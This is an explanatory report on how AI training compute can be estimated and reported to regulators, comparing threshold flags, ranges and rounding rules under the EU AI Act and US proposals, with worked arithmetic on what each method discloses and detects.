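# Reporting AI compute usage by thresholds, ranges, noisy figures and totals

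## What a compute usage report contains, what it can reveal and what it is for

Developers train the largest AI models in data centers, on thousands or tens of thousands of specialized chips that work together for weeks or months. Many developers rent these chips from cloud companies (providers) such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Providers have to know how much computing each customer uses, at least for billing. Regulators want some of the same information because the amount of computing that went into a model is a rough guide to what the model can do, and outsiders can estimate that amount before the developer releases anything.

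In a compute usage report, a provider or developer states how much computing a customer, training run or model used. The report may go to a regulator, another authority, a business partner or the public. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers. Laws attach duties to certain amounts, called thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model's training passes 10²⁵ FLOP.

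Exact usage figures are commercially sensitive, but a provider can report less precise information instead. It can state only whether a customer crossed a threshold, give a broad range, add random noise to the figure, or publish totals over many customers. Each method protects customers to some degree, but can also make a large training run harder to find. There is little experience with such reports, so judgments about them rely on arithmetic and on what happened in other regulated fields.

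### Two ways to calculate compute

One way is to count machines and time. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the standard formula:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is utilization, the average share of that peak speed that the chips reached. One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. With a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilization of 50%, the total is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

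The number of chips and the hours appear on an invoice, and the peak speed on a data sheet, but utilization is harder to determine. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, put it between 20% and 60% for language models. Chips run below peak speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. If only utilization is unknown, the highest estimate of compute is therefore three times the lowest. Peak speed also depends on the number format. The same chip typically runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and a customer may use both. Where jobs with different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest format and accepting that the result may be too high.

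A developer can also work from the design of the model, without looking at the machines:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model processes in training. The six arises because, for each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens thus takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. D counts a token each time the model processes it, so 61 billion tokens repeated 164 times count as 10 trillion.

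The formula leaves out some of the computation that long texts require, but the omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. A more important correction applies to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, so P should include only the active ones.

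Normally only the developer knows P and D, so a provider has to work from the hardware. The two methods can disagree by up to a factor of two when some of the inputs are guesses. If a developer gets 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP from one method and 1.6 × 10²⁵ from the other, the harmonic mean, which Erben and colleagues suggest for combining them, is about 1.07 × 10²⁵. That is just above the EU threshold, although one estimate is well below it. Erben and colleagues would have regulators ask for both estimates and compare them, but would treat a gap as evidence of non-compliance only when it is implausibly large (more than tenfold).

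Such comparisons can expose inconsistencies, but not a developer who falsifies both estimates consistently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on self-reported figures, and that none had set up an independent technical check. This reliance on unchecked self-reporting is the main reason for interest in the providers, who keep their own records.

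### What providers already record

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sorts these records into five groups, drawing on privacy policies, other public material and conversations with providers.

| Record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, times of access | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
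| Cluster (linked machines) | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Node (one machine) | Chip utilization, memory traffic | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No, by design | Does not arise |

Billing records are the most useful of these for a usage report, since they contain N and L and identify the chip, which gives H. The provider can combine them with an assumed utilization to calculate what Heim and colleagues call a theoretical compute budget. With node records, the provider can measure utilization instead of assuming it and so calculate an empirical figure. Neither calculation requires the provider to look at a customer's code or data.

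*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a method that closely follows this one. Cloud providers would apply the hardware formula to every job, add up the results for each customer and check the sum against the total chip-hours they billed.

They would file the totals twice a year with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs export controls, or with accredited auditors.

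More precise measurement is possible in principle. Chips such as the H100 already contain counters that track operations, but Ansari notes that their makers designed them for debugging and that firmware can access them, so they are weak evidence if a customer or operator wants to cheat. Tamper-resistant counters still need years of development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) states that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from sensors outside the chip. Hardware failures also limit how much detail is practical. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log for every chip.

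The larger gap is that a provider sees only its own machines, so its records leave out a customer's private data center and any machines the customer rents elsewhere. If the developer and the provider belong to the same company, the provider's figure is hardly an independent check.

### Runs, models, customers and periods

A figure in FLOP can describe a run, a model or a customer's total usage, and confusing these leads to larger errors than rounding does. A run is one continuous piece of training. A model may be the product of several runs. For example, a main run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later fine-tuning of 2 × 10²⁴ give a model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, although neither run reached 10²⁵. A customer's total also includes experiments, abandoned attempts and running finished models for users.

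The EU threshold applies to models, but providers record usage by customer. Heim and colleagues therefore treat a customer's total as an upper bound on any single job. A customer who used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a cluster cannot have trained a model there with 10²⁵. But a total above 10²⁵ does not show that any single job reached that level, because 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP may be one large run or a hundred small ones.

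The bound also applies only to the period the total covers. If a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is spread evenly over two quarters, each quarterly report shows 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A regulator who wants to apply a threshold to whole runs would have to add up the totals from successive periods, or look at the rate of use as well as the amount.

Some reporting systems cover computing capacity rather than usage. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), China's data-center operators report the theoretical peak speed of their equipment every quarter, in EFLOPS (10¹⁸ FLOP per second). Random inspections cover at least a tenth of machine rooms. Capacity sets an upper limit on use. For example, one EFLOPS of equipment running at peak speed for 90 days produces about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Capacity figures do not show whether the machines were used or who used them.

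### What a recipient can work out from an exact figure

Suppose a provider or developer reports that a run used 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a competitor sees the figure. If the competitor believes that the training data came to 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, the second formula gives the size of the model:

P = C / (6 × D) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ / (9 × 10¹³) ≈ 267 billion parameters

A competitor who knows only that the run used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP gets a much vaguer estimate, from 111 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. The estimate's accuracy also depends on the guess about the amount of training data. If the number of tokens could be anything from 10 to 20 trillion, even the exact compute figure gives a range of 200 to 400 billion parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation gives the number of active parameters, not the total.

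The budget follows from the hardware formula. On chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100, and at 40% utilization, 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 16.7 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that costs $33 million. The cost ranges from $22 million at 60% utilization to $67 million at 20%. Reporting chip-hours instead of FLOP would reveal the budget more directly but the model's size less directly.

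How much a report reveals about timing depends on the reporting period. Suppose a customer's monthly total jumps from 10²³ to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, stays there for three months and falls back. Anyone who reads the monthly figures can date the beginning and end of what looks like a run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and can start guessing when a new model will appear. A single quarterly total would show the amount without the dates.

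Developers guard some of these facts more closely than others. Erben and colleagues judge that a model's architecture and the size of its training data are usually more sensitive than hardware utilization, which is one of their reasons for preferring hardware-based figures. That preference is reasonable, but as the example above shows, a hardware-based figure for a single run can still reveal the model's size when combined with a good guess about the data. A customer's total protects the model's size better, because the recipient does not know how much of the total went into training.

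### Uncertainty in the figure itself

An "exact" figure is one that nobody has deliberately blurred, but it may still be an estimate. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines let developers estimate training compute by any method, provided that in their best judgment the result is accurate within 30% of the reported estimate. Developers must document their assumptions. The Commission says it allows this because they may have to make the estimate before training ends.

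For a reported 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true amount may then lie between 1.68 × 10²⁵ and 3.12 × 10²⁵. If the model was trained on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, it has between 187 and 347 billion parameters. If the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true amount could be above or below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The 30% is a tolerance and doesn't measure how wrong estimates usually are. It applies to developers' estimates for models, not providers' totals for customers. A provider's error may be smaller if it has good node records, or larger if it has to guess utilization.

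People also disagree about what belongs in the count. During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The Commission does not require developers to count the repeated work, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, guidance from an association of large AI developers, recommends leaving it out. The chips' counters include it, so a provider that reads them can report 50% more than the developer for the same run, even if both are honest.

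Other exclusions are more contentious. The Commission leaves out failed experiments whose results the developer discards, and the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs help to train a smaller one. It does count compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for counting all the compute a project uses, except for work that serves only to reduce risks to society. They think narrow rules encourage developers to move compute into exempt activities. They cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million did not include training the teacher model.

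This dispute matters a great deal for a model's official figure but less for a provider's total, which includes both exempt and non-exempt work. A provider's total therefore cannot be used to determine whether a particular model crossed a legal threshold.

### Judging a report by disclosure and detection

Regulators can use these figures to check what developers declare and to find undeclared runs. Heim and colleagues add other uses, including national statistics on computing, estimates of environmental impact and tracing responsibility after an incident. Statistics don't require customers' names, but searching for an undeclared run is pointless without a way to trace it to the customer.

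We can judge any form of reporting by how much it reveals and how well it supports that search. Disclosure is how much a report narrows what the recipient could already infer. The simplest measure of it is the width of the range that remains possible. Because customers' compute usage can differ by factors of thousands, this width is more useful as a ratio of the top of the range to the bottom.

Bits give a common scale for comparing how much reports disclose. A report that narrows the possibilities to a range the recipient had given probability p discloses log₂(1/p) bits. Each bit halves the possibilities. In the table's example, the recipient at first knows only that a run used between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, and considers each factor of ten equally likely. The run actually used 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the last column again assumes 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens.

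| What the recipient learns | Top of range ÷ bottom | Bits disclosed | Possible parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 0 | 0.1 billion to 1.1 trillion |
| Between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP | 10 | 2.0 | 111 billion to 1.1 trillion |
| 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within 30% | 1.86 | 3.9 | 187 to 347 billion |
| 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, correct to two digits | 1.04 | 7.8 | 261 to 272 billion |

How much a usage report reveals depends as much on what is already known as on the report itself. Meta has published the size of Llama 3.1 405B and the number of chips that trained it, so a usage report on that run would disclose very little. The same report on a secretive start-up could disclose a great deal. The number of bits disclosed also doesn't measure how sensitive the information is, because a single bit can reveal the fact a competitor wanted.

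Detection has two error rates. The miss rate is the share of threshold crossings that the system fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-crossings that it flags. When crossings are rare, most flags can be false even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers and 3 are over the threshold. A 1% false alarm rate for the other 997 gives about 10 false flags. Even if the system catches all 3 real cases, only 3 of about 13 flags are correct.

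In general, with b as the share of customers over the threshold, m as the miss rate and f as the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

(1 − m) × b / [(1 − m) × b + f × (1 − b)]

The same provider would have about one false flag beside the three real ones at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and about 50 at a rate of 5%. Heim and colleagues discussed software that recognizes types of computing work with 95% accuracy, and warned that a 5% error rate may be too high given how serious it is to report an innocent customer to a regulator.

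Recent results are better but not conclusive. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a system that separated training from other work with 97% accuracy, using only the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip. That result, from one chip in a laboratory, may not hold in a data center full of paying customers, and overall accuracy doesn't show how often innocent customers would be flagged. If 3% of them were, the provider with 1,000 customers would have 30 false flags.

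Unlike mistakes in recognizing a type of work, mistakes in measuring an amount cause false alarms almost entirely among customers close to the threshold. A 30% error will not push a customer at a hundredth of the threshold over it. The number of customers close to or over the threshold is uncertain and changes fast. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months. Erben and colleagues' earlier projections, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. As crossings become more common, a given false alarm rate reduces the credibility of each flag less, but the regulator has more cases to examine.

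### Five customers and one threshold

The comparison uses an invented provider with five customers, which must apply a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP per customer per quarter. The EU uses the same number but applies it to the compute used to train a model over its whole development. The last column converts each total into the number of H100-class chips that would produce it by running for all 90 days at 40% utilization, with each chip contributing about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

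| Customer | Compute in the quarter (FLOP) | Share of the threshold | Equivalent chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 × 10²² | 0.3% | 10 |
| Birch | 4 × 10²³ | 4% | 130 |
| Cedar | 2 × 10²⁴ | 20% | 640 |
| Damson | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | 92% | 3,000 |
| Elm | 6 × 10²⁵ | 600% | 19,300 |

The provider knows these totals exactly, so any loss of information comes from the form of the report, not from bad measurement. Elm is the only customer over the threshold. Damson's total may be ordinary business that happened to reach 92% of the threshold, or a single training run that someone planned to stop short of 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator cannot tell which from the exact figure, but can see that there is a reason to ask. With a measurement error of 30%, the regulator could not even be sure that Damson was under the threshold, since the true total could be anything from 6.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

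## Reporting only that a threshold was crossed

A threshold report gives one piece of information about a customer: whether its usage passed a fixed amount. If x is the customer's compute in the period and T is the threshold, the report is

R(x) = 1 if x > T, and 0 otherwise

For the provider with five customers, T is 10²⁵ FLOP per quarter. The report is 1 for Elm and 0 for the other four. Alder, at 0.3% of the threshold, and Damson, at 92%, both get a 0, although Damson used about 300 times as much compute. The report also doesn't show that Elm exceeded the threshold sixfold. Elm would also get a 1 at 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP or at 10²⁷.

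Because the provider knows the totals exactly, the miss rate and false alarm rate are both zero. The regulator learns which customer crossed the threshold, but has no more reason to question Damson than Alder.

How much a threshold report discloses depends on how surprising the answer is. If the recipient starts with the same range as before, 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, a 1 has a probability of one in four and discloses 2 bits, while a 0 discloses about 0.4 bits. The average is 0.8 bits, and no yes-or-no report can average more than one. The difference between the two answers is much larger when crossings are rare. If 3 of 1,000 customers cross, a 1 discloses about 8.4 bits about that customer, while a 0 discloses only 0.004. The method therefore protects customers far below the threshold very well, but protects those above it much less.

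### Laws that use compute thresholds

The main laws with compute thresholds apply to developers, not cloud providers, and they require developers who cross the threshold to do much more than report that they crossed it.

| Law | What counts | Who has duties | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model | The model's developer | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, with supporting evidence |
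| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations to train a model | The developer, with the strictest rules for those with revenue of $500 million or more | Published safety framework, reports of serious incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Similar to California |

The EU rule comes closest to a threshold report. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Erben and colleagues explain that the notice must include the information needed to demonstrate this, so the Commission receives an estimate as well as confirmation that the model meets or will meet the threshold. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. It can also try to show that the model poses no systemic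 risk despite its size.

The American state laws use the threshold to decide which developers have duties. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California does not require developers to give separate notice that a model has passed 10²⁶ operations. Publishing the required framework suggests that a large developer has trained such a model or begun to, although some companies published similar documents before they had to.

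New York's law takes effect in January 2027. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, it originally set a $100 million floor on compute cost and covered distilled models, which are smaller models that learn from larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations goes back to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. The order required developers to report on models above that level and owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly. Companies would have had to notify the department of any training run above the threshold that was under way or planned within six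 months, and then answer detailed questions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the proposal never took effect.

The order's threshold for clusters was a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, and a bill in the 118th U.S. Congress used the same number to define the data centers it would cover. A cluster with that capacity has about 100,000 H100-class chips. At 40% utilization, it would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. An inspector can check capacity more easily than usage.

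In a pure threshold report, the recipient learns only whether the threshold was crossed. In most laws and bills, crossing it triggers fuller disclosure. A 2025 bill discussed in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* is an extreme example. It would require developers above 10²⁶ operations to hand over code, training data and the model's parameters on request. Under such a rule, Elm would lose nearly all its confidentiality and Damson would lose none. That gives a customer in Damson's position a strong reason to stay just under the threshold.

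### The dispute over a US federal threshold

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills before Congress on December 4: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications. The regulator could raise this number but not lower it, and would have to review it at least every two years. The bill tracker PolicyRisk reports that developers above the threshold would also have to register, which would identify them as having crossed it. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, so the threshold may have changed.

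The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, limit how fast a developer increases the inputs to its models. If compute were one of those inputs, threshold reports would not be enough to enforce the limit. A developer that went from 2 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would report a 1 (threshold crossed) both times, and the regulator could not see that its compute had doubled.

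The argument about where to set the threshold concerns a different text, a draft bill by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The bill sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked it in an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On November 30 he added that leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed level, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. In his view, large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, so the rule would help companies already ahead.

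The cost of computing makes his concern plausible. At 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, while 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. Erben and colleagues also preferred 10²⁶ in 2025, but mainly because they thought a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover more models than regulators could assess, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

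An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), but the reported response did not address the number. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has based his case for federal legislation on dangers such as biological attacks and loss of human control, which also does not explain why the threshold should be 10²⁵ rather than 10²⁶.

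The best argument for a lower threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less compute. A threshold of 10²⁶ would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. The Center for Data Innovation makes this point about efficiency and adds that developers can derive a small, capable model from a large one at a fraction of the cost. But it concludes that the law should define frontier models by capability rather than lower the threshold.

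Sacks objects to the duties that come with crossing a threshold. His objection applies much less to a requirement to send a yes-or-no notice, which costs little. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies by revenue. California does so for its strictest rules, and a federal draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. A low threshold for notices and a higher one for audits would address much of both sides' concern.

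### Runs that span two reporting periods

If the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP per quarter, a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP spread evenly over two quarters produces two zeros. A regulator could add exact figures to get the total, but from two zeros it can infer only that the customer used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the half-year. The same run completed in one quarter would produce a flag.

Providers can fix this by adding up each customer's usage over a moving window. Each day, the provider totals the last 180 days and reports if the sum exceeds the threshold. Since training typically takes two to six months, this would catch nearly any run above 10²⁵ FLOP on that provider's machines. But it would also flag more customers who haven't trained anything large. At its usual rate, Damson would use 1.84 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 180 days and be flagged. For steady users, doubling the window has the same effect as halving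 the threshold.

A moving window raises another problem if the provider reports crossings immediately. Suppose Elm starts work on the first day of the quarter and uses its 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a steady rate. It crosses the threshold on day 15. A recipient who knows the starting date and assumes steady use can calculate that Elm will use six times the threshold in 90 days, the figure the report was supposed to hide. Reporting all crossings together at the end of the quarter avoids this, but delays the news by up to three months.

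### Estimates close to the threshold

The EU's 30% allowance for estimates matters more for a yes-or-no report than for an exact one, because a small error can reverse the answer. There are three obvious rules for estimates close to the threshold:

- **Use the estimate as it stands.** A model with an estimate of 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP goes unreported, even if its true compute was over the threshold.
- **Report if the true amount could be over.** This lowers the effective threshold to about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It prevents misses as long as the error stays within 30%, but causes false alarms.
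- **Report only if the true amount must be over.** This raises the effective threshold to about 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has the opposite effect.

If a report leads only to a follow-up question, requiring developers to report possible crossings seems best, since a false alarm does little harm. If a report leads to audits or penalties, developers who did not cross the threshold need more protection from false alarms.

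If developers could give a third answer, "too close to call", the recipient of that answer would learn that the estimate lies between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A recipient who began with the range from 10²² to 10²⁶ would gain 3.9 bits of information, about as much as from a reported figure that is accurate within 30%. The developers closest to the threshold would therefore lose most of the protection that a threshold report offers.

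### Notice before training starts

A developer often knows before training starts that a model will cross the threshold. Under the EU rule, the two-week notification period then begins immediately, so the notice is based on the training plan. Erben and colleagues identify six points at which the developer's knowledge improves.

| Point in development | Timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
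| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Rough size of the model, maximum compute available |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, amount of training data |
| Scaling experiments (small trial runs) | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested architecture and settings |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, chips set aside |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use |
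| End of training | Usually 2 to 6 months later | Final compute |

The study proposes that the developer send a first notice when it commits the chips, a more detailed one when training ends and another when the model is final. The study is inconsistent about the timing of the first notice. Its summary puts the notice three to four weeks before training, but the table puts the commitment of resources no more than two weeks before.

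Staging the notices addresses a trade-off between early warning and accuracy. A notice at the planning stage gives the regulator months to prepare but may concern a model that is never trained, while a notice after training is accurate but too late to prevent anything. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed first notice would be of limited use for assessing risk, because there is no model to test yet. It also fits badly with continuous training, where a developer keeps updating a model and there is no single moment of commitment. For that case, they suggest a notice when the developer commits to a training program that it expects to cross the threshold within a set time.

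These notices would reveal more than whether a threshold was crossed, because the first would include the number and type of chips, expected utilization, and the shortest and longest planned duration. If a developer plans to use 10,000 H100-class chips at 40% utilization for 60 to 90 days, the recipient can calculate a range of about 2.1 to 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is narrower than the range left by the 30% allowance. A regulator that wanted only early warning could ask for a yes or no at each stage, but the dates of the notices would still show roughly how long training took.

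A cloud provider could make a similar forecast from bookings. A customer that reserves 10,000 such chips for 90 days will use between 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 20% utilization and 4.6 × 10²⁵ at 60%, so the total will exceed 10²⁵ anywhere in that range. With 4,000 chips the range is 0.6 to 1.8 × 10²⁵, so the provider couldn't tell from the booking alone whether the total would exceed 10²⁵.

### When a flag identifies the customer

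A regulator usually needs to know who crossed the threshold, but the public may not, so a provider could publish that a customer crossed it without naming them. This protects the customer better when many others could also have crossed it.

Suppose the provider with five customers announces that one of them passed 10²⁵ FLOP in the quarter. An outsider who knows roughly how many chips each customer rents can rule out Alder, Birch and Cedar. Crossing the threshold takes about 3,250 H100-class chips running for the whole quarter at 40% utilization, or about 2,170 at 60%, and Cedar has only 640. Damson has 3,000, so it could have crossed at 60%. But if the outsider also knows that Elm has just trained a very large model, the announcement almost certainly refers to Elm, and the outsider can then infer that Damson stayed under the threshold.

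Until recently, an anonymous report that a model had crossed 10²⁶ FLOP could have revealed its developer. The first model to pass that threshold was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, so a report of a crossing around that time would have pointed to xAI. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Anonymity should improve as more developers cross the threshold. A lower threshold also makes it harder to guess who crossed it, an advantage of 10²⁵ FLOP that the American debate has largely ignored.

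### What silence tells a recipient

If every customer over the threshold T has to report, a recipient who trusts the system can conclude that a customer who doesn't report used no more than T. For example, if Damson told investors that it was training a model as large as the industry leaders' models, its absence from a published list of customers that crossed the threshold would count against that claim.

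How much weight silence deserves depends on the miss rate. With b as the probability of a crossing before the recipient looks at the reports, m as the miss rate and f as the false alarm rate, the probability that a silent customer crossed is

b × m / [b × m + (1 − b) × (1 − f)]

If a regulator considers a developer 50% likely to have crossed the threshold and there are no false alarms, the absence of a report lowers that probability to zero when every crossing is reported. If 20% of crossings go unreported, the probability falls to 17%, and if half do, only to 33%. Regulators have little basis for estimating the share of crossings that go unreported, because they do not hear about them. A customer may also have trained its model in its own data center, where the provider could not see it.

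A flag can also be absent for reasons unrelated to usage. If the regulator raised the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, Elm's flag would disappear even if its usage stayed the same. Recipients therefore need to know which threshold applied on which date. This would matter particularly if the threshold were set at a tenth of the largest known training run, an option Erben and colleagues considered, because it would rise as developers trained larger models.

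Requiring companies to file every period, even when the answer is no, would remove some of the ambiguity. Under a limited version of this in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, companies that had once reported would have had to keep filing for several quarters, if only to confirm that they had nothing to report. The regulator could then tell a "no" from a missing form, but not a false "no" from a true one. Requiring every cloud customer to file would also produce a lot of paperwork about companies like Alder.

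### Several thresholds

A second, lower threshold can provide early warning. If the provider also reports customers above 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the regulator sees that Damson and Elm crossed the lower threshold and that only Elm crossed the higher one. The regulator still cannot tell that Damson reached 92% of the higher threshold, but it knows that Damson used between 50% and 100% of that amount. Each threshold can carry different duties, such as a simple notice at the lower one and an audit at the higher one.

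Each added threshold makes the report more like a range. With thresholds at 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, there are four possible results. Alder has crossed none, Birch one, Cedar and Damson two, and Elm all three. Reporting that Cedar crossed exactly two thresholds is the same as reporting that it used more than 10²⁴ and no more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In general, k thresholds for the same quantity and period divide customers into k + 1 bands. If the provider reports each crossing when it happens, the reports reveal more than a range, because the time between two crossings also shows how fast the customer is using compute.

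Thresholds in different laws can combine in the same way. If a large developer notifies the Commission of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP but publishes no framework in California, the model probably used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. This inference is less reliable than one from two thresholds in the same law, because the rules for counting compute differ and the developer may fall below California's revenue limit or may have failed to comply.

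## Reporting in broad ranges

Instead of a yes or no, a provider can report which of several bands a customer's total falls into. The edges of the bands define the system. With x again as the customer's compute in the period, the report is

B(x) = the number of edges that x exceeds

Band widths are easiest to compare as the ratio of the upper edge to the lower edge. With the edges from the last example, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, the two middle bands each span a factor of 10. The lowest band usually starts at zero, and the highest has no upper edge, so it gives the recipient only a minimum.

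If the top band starts at the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the recipient learns as much about Elm as from a threshold report. All the extra information is about customers below the threshold, so replacing a threshold report with bands mostly affects the privacy of small customers. If the recipient already knows that Alder used between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold report discloses 0.4 bits about Alder, while a band discloses 2 bits.

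### Rounding down or to the nearest value

A provider that reports only the order of magnitude of a figure is also using bands, but the edges depend on how it rounds. For example, 9.2 × 10²⁴ becomes 10²⁴ if the provider rounds down to a power of ten, but 10²⁵ if it rounds to the nearest one.

"Nearest" can be measured by difference or by ratio. The halfway point between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ is 5.5 × 10²⁴ by difference, but about 3.2 × 10²⁴ by ratio, because multiplying 10²⁴ by 3.2 twice gives about 10²⁵. The three rules give different results for three of the five customers.

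| Customer | Total (FLOP) | Rounded down | Nearest by difference | Nearest by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 × 10²² | 10²² | 10²² | 10²² |
| Birch | 4 × 10²³ | 10²³ | 10²³ | 10²⁴ |
| Cedar | 2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Damson | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Elm | 6 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |

Rounding down is better for checking a threshold that is a power of ten. If the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a result of 10²⁵ means the customer reached it, and 10²⁴ means it did not. When providers round to the nearest value by difference, 10²⁵ can stand for anything from 5.5 × 10²⁴ to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator who treats that result as a crossing will wrongly flag Damson, while one who waits for 10²⁶ will miss every customer between 10²⁵ and 5.5 × 10²⁵.

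Providers also need to use the same rule every time. If one provider rounds Damson's total down to 10²⁴ and another rounds it to the nearest power of ten, 10²⁵, a recipient who knows both rules can conclude that the total lies between 5.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP (or between 3.2 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ if the second provider rounded by ratio).

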